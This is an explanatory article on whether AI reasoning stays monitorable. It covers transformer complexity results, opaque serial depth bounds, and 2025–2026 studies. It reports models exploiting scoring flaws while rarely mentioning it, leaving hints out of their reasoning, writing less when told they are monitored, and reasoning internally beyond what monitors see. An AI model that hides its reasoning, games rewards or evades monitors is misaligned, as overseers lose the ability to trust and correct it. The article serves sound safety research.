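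Following a path is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input grows. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most researchers believe, then path-following is outside TC⁰. Nobody has proved that they differ, and in August 2026 it was still open whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

The table shows how written steps change what a transformer can do with an input of length n. The results assume slightly different idealised forms of attention.

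| Written steps | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | all that take linear time, and none that need more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | exactly those that take polynomial time |
| Unlimited | everything that any computer can solve |

The proof of the last result has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. A transformer can't hold an unlimited tape. It writes down what the machine does at each step and works out the tape from that record. Suppose the machine starts at cell 0 and the record so far is:

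1. write 1, move right
2. write 0, move right
3. write 1, move left

The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the machine is now at cell 1. The last time it was there was step 2, when it wrote 0, so it now reads 0. Attention can do both the adding and the looking up. (This power is also what makes almost every general question about such a model undecidable.)

Letting a transformer write more steps keeps expanding the range of problems it can solve. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that, for any r(n) of at least n and any ε above 0, a transformer that may write about r(n)^(1+ε) steps can solve problems that no transformer can solve in about r(n) steps. For example, some problems need more than n² steps but no more than n^2.1. Unlike the result about paths, this one doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture.

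All these theorems are about what some choice of weights could do with inputs of unlimited length. They don't show how long a path has to be before a particular model needs to write anything down. They also treat tokens only as causes of later computation. A transformer that imitates a Turing machine has to be able to use its record, whether or not a person could read it.

### Opaque serial depth

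*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument about safety on this kind of result. Inside a transformer, results pass only from earlier layers to later ones. To get a result from the last layer back to the first, the model has to write a token. So if a task takes a long enough series of dependent steps, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, where a person or another model can monitor it for misbehaviour.

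How long is long enough? Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to measure it. They treat a network as a circuit in which each gate does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers or applying ReLU to one. The depth of the circuit is the length of the longest path through it. Many circuits compute the same function f, so they take the shallowest:

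Depth(f) = the smallest longest path among circuits for f whose size is polynomial in S

where S is the number of parameters. The limit on size is there because a giant table of answers can also be written as a fairly shallow circuit, and nobody would say that looking up an answer in a table was reasoning.

The two-of-three neuron has a depth of at most 4. Multiplying the three inputs by their weights takes one step, because the multiplications happen in parallel. Adding the three products takes two steps, because each gate adds only two numbers, and comparing the total with the threshold takes one more. With thirty inputs the depth would be only 7, since most of the extra additions can also happen in parallel.

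To get the opaque serial depth, someone first marks the points in the computation that people can read. The measure is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary language model every token is readable, so it is the depth of a single pass through the network. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. These are their bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at the longest text each one accepts:

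| Model | Layers | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, because the extra parameters mostly add work that the network does in parallel. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the largest model's bound of 11,662. That many steps is less reasoning than it sounds, because each step is a single addition or multiplication, and each layer uses nearly 200 of them.

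Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates bounds on opaque depth automatically, though its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. It gives 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. They conclude that mixtures of experts probably have lower opaque depth. They may be right, but some of the difference comes from the number of layers, since the mixture they measured has 28 and Gemma has 48.

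A low bound is more informative than a high one because it limits how many steps in a row the model can carry out unseen, whereas a high bound doesn't show that the model uses the depth it has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also warn that theory may be a poor guide here, since a real network can be far less efficient than the best circuit for the same function.

The paper's biggest caveat is that "readable" has no formal definition, so someone has to decide what counts. If the model used tokens to mean something different from what people take them to mean, the unreadable part of its computation would span the whole chain of thought rather than a single forward pass.

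### Why the words should keep their human meanings

The main reason to think that tokens are readable is that models learn from text people wrote. To predict such text well, a model has to use words like "seven" and "because" much as people do, and it would be odd for it to use them quite differently in its own reasoning.

This argument is weaker when training also has other goals. Developers reward reasoning models for getting the right answer, which favours whatever writing helps, whether or not people can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought in March 2026 that this pressure was still much weaker than the influence of human text, but that a lot more of it could make the reasoning harder to read. A transformer can also, in theory, carry hidden information in normal-looking text, so the argument is only about what training makes likely.

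Researchers can test whether a model relies only on what its written reasoning means to people by replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase and letting the model continue. For instance, they might change "Two is enough, so yes" to "That makes at least two, which means yes". If the model relied only on the meaning, it should do as well as before. If it relied on something else, such as the exact wording, the paraphrase will probably destroy that and the model will do worse. Unfamiliar wording can also make a model do worse even if it relied only on the meaning, so the researchers first train it a little on the texts they compare.

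A model whose answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning would also pass this test, since paraphrasing the reasoning couldn't change the answer. The test therefore must be paired with one that shows whether the text affects the answer at all, such as deleting it or changing a step, as with K and B.

Even when every word means what it seems to, a reader may not learn how the model got from one statement to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with text diffusion models, which write a whole passage at once and then revise it several times. If one draft has "The answer is 8" and the next has "The answer is 7", the model has evidently changed its best guess, but the drafts, though readable, don't show why. An ordinary chain of thought usually explains more, because it imitates how people write when they explain their reasoning. The measure of opaque depth doesn't capture this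 difference, because both kinds of model count as readable at every step.

### Whether models mention what influenced them

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known test of whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, they attributed the switch to the hint, allowing for switches that would have happened by chance. They then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

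Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. The rates varied with the kind of hint. When the prompt contained an answer that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%.

The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The reasoning that left it out sometimes contained an elaborate argument for the hinted answer, even when that answer was wrong. More training on problems with checkable answers raised the scores at first, but they levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

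Chen, Benton and colleagues also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn full marks without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These results are compatible with the argument that long reasoning has to appear in the text. A model can easily pick an answer that is already in the prompt in a single pass, so it doesn't have to write about the hint. The experiments are good evidence that a chain of thought is an unreliable report of how a model reached its answer, but they leave open whether the model needs one to reach the answer when a task is too long for a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies in which models had to write out their reasoning to do the tasks well, and struggled to hide what they were doing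 from a monitor.

A monitor doesn't need a confession anyway. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measure how much someone can work out from a model's reasoning, with three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change some of the prompts, perhaps by adding a hint, and a monitor has to tell which ones they changed.
- In a process test, the model answers a hard question correctly, and the monitor has to identify the steps it used.
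- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something about the final response.

If the reasoning supports B and then abruptly switches to C, a monitor might well suspect that the model was influenced by a hint the text never mentions. So reasoning can score badly as a report of how the model reached its answer and still be useful evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone.

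### How the position changed during 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI researchers reported that models were surprisingly bad at following rules about what their reasoning contained. This is fairly good news, because a model that can't shape its reasoning when asked may not be able to disguise it either. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with further training after the initial phase, and also fell when models reasoned for longer.

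By November the evidence was less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines how well a model does without written reasoning and how much control it has over the reasoning it writes. Some changes in architecture improved performance without written reasoning, as did lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) could increase control, as could training on text written by other models. These findings are in tension with the March result, in which more training after the initial phase went with less control.

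The team calls both quantities imperfect proxies for monitorability. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor, according to the Russian business site Инк. But Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The link with perplexity is the most worrying part, because lowering perplexity is one of the main ways developers improve models generally. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the same link from several sources and argues that every leading laboratory should publish its own figures, as OpenAI has done. If the link holds, ordinary progress will make models' reasoning less visible even if no developer intends it.

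The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, came to a similar view in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

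凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Under the same condition, the best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty. The model didn't necessarily do 40 minutes' worth of steps in sequence, because a network can try many ideas at once and may recognise a familiar type of problem immediately. Still, a model can evidently do a good deal of work internally that people assumed it would have to write down.

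AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they do this in normal use. OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored. If so, researchers can't assume that the reasoning they read in a test is typical.

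凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as less monitorable than its predecessors, and that OpenAI found a significant drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) had already reported in September, in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, that safety researchers were concerned that Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to disclose such changes.

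Training can also make the reasoning less informative without making it any shorter. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a small experiment from the safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, in which the training process had access to the model's reasoning while scoring its work. The share of reward hacks (high scores earned without properly doing the task) that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Signs of reward hacking became more common overall, while words associated with it became rarer. In a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This was not a production model, but the comparison is good evidence that using the reasoning in scoring made the model less candid in it.

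*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that models' reasoning also reveals less after training that rewards something other than what the developers wanted. This is consistent with the older result from Anthropic, in which models learned to exploit a flawed score and hardly ever mentioned doing so.

Readable reasoning also has a financial cost, even where it is technically possible. Инк describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, and a company that answers millions of requests a day would have to pay for that extra computation on every request.

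### Models that reason in activations

Some designs let a model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times for each token. If Gemma 3 27B ran its layers four times per token, the bound on its opaque depth would rise from 11,662 to about 47,000, with no added weights. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which might help explain its results on problems it solves without written working.

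Other designs replace the written tokens. Normally, a model uses its final activations to choose one token and starts the next step from that token. Gemma 3 1B has 262,144 tokens to choose from, so each choice carries at most 18 bits of information. The vector behind the choice has 1,152 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 18,432 bits, or 1,024 times as much. In continuous chain of thought, the model skips the choice and feeds the vector directly into the next step. It can then pass on far more information, including several half-formed ideas at once, which would appeal to developers.

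The effect on opaque depth depends on how the model passes results from one step to the next. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of activations per token, and C the number of unwritten steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer with continuous chain of thought | L × C × (log T + log D) |
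| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | no limit |

If a model like Gemma 3 1B took a thousand unwritten steps, the bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. The argument that long reasoning must pass through readable text would then no longer apply, because the model could follow a path of a thousand links and write only the last letter.

People can edit written reasoning steps as well as read them. Someone can change K to B and see whether the answer changes, or correct a mistake halfway through and let the model continue. Investigators can reread the steps after an accident. If a model reasoned in vectors, people would first have to translate the vectors into text, and the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce may be false.

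Some of these designs are still readable. In one compromise, the model passes on its probabilities for all possible next tokens. If it gives "seven" 60% and "eight" 40%, the next step receives a blend of the two, which people can still read as a weighted list of words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as readable, partly because only a few of the possible lines of reasoning seem to matter in practice. Continuous vectors might also be readable if training kept them close to the vectors for real words, but probably not if it rewarded them only for helping to solve problems.

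Readers also can't tell from the length of a chain of thought how much of the reasoning it contains. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests the Ouro models, a family of looped transformers, at four loops and at eight. On most of the eight tasks, the models wrote about the same amount at both settings, and changes in length did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability. A developer who doubled the number of loops might see reasoning that looked as thorough as before.

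AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when a model would need a lot of reasoning to do something harmful. Its usefulness in those cases depends on the model having to write that reasoning down, and each of these designs reduces how much it has to write.
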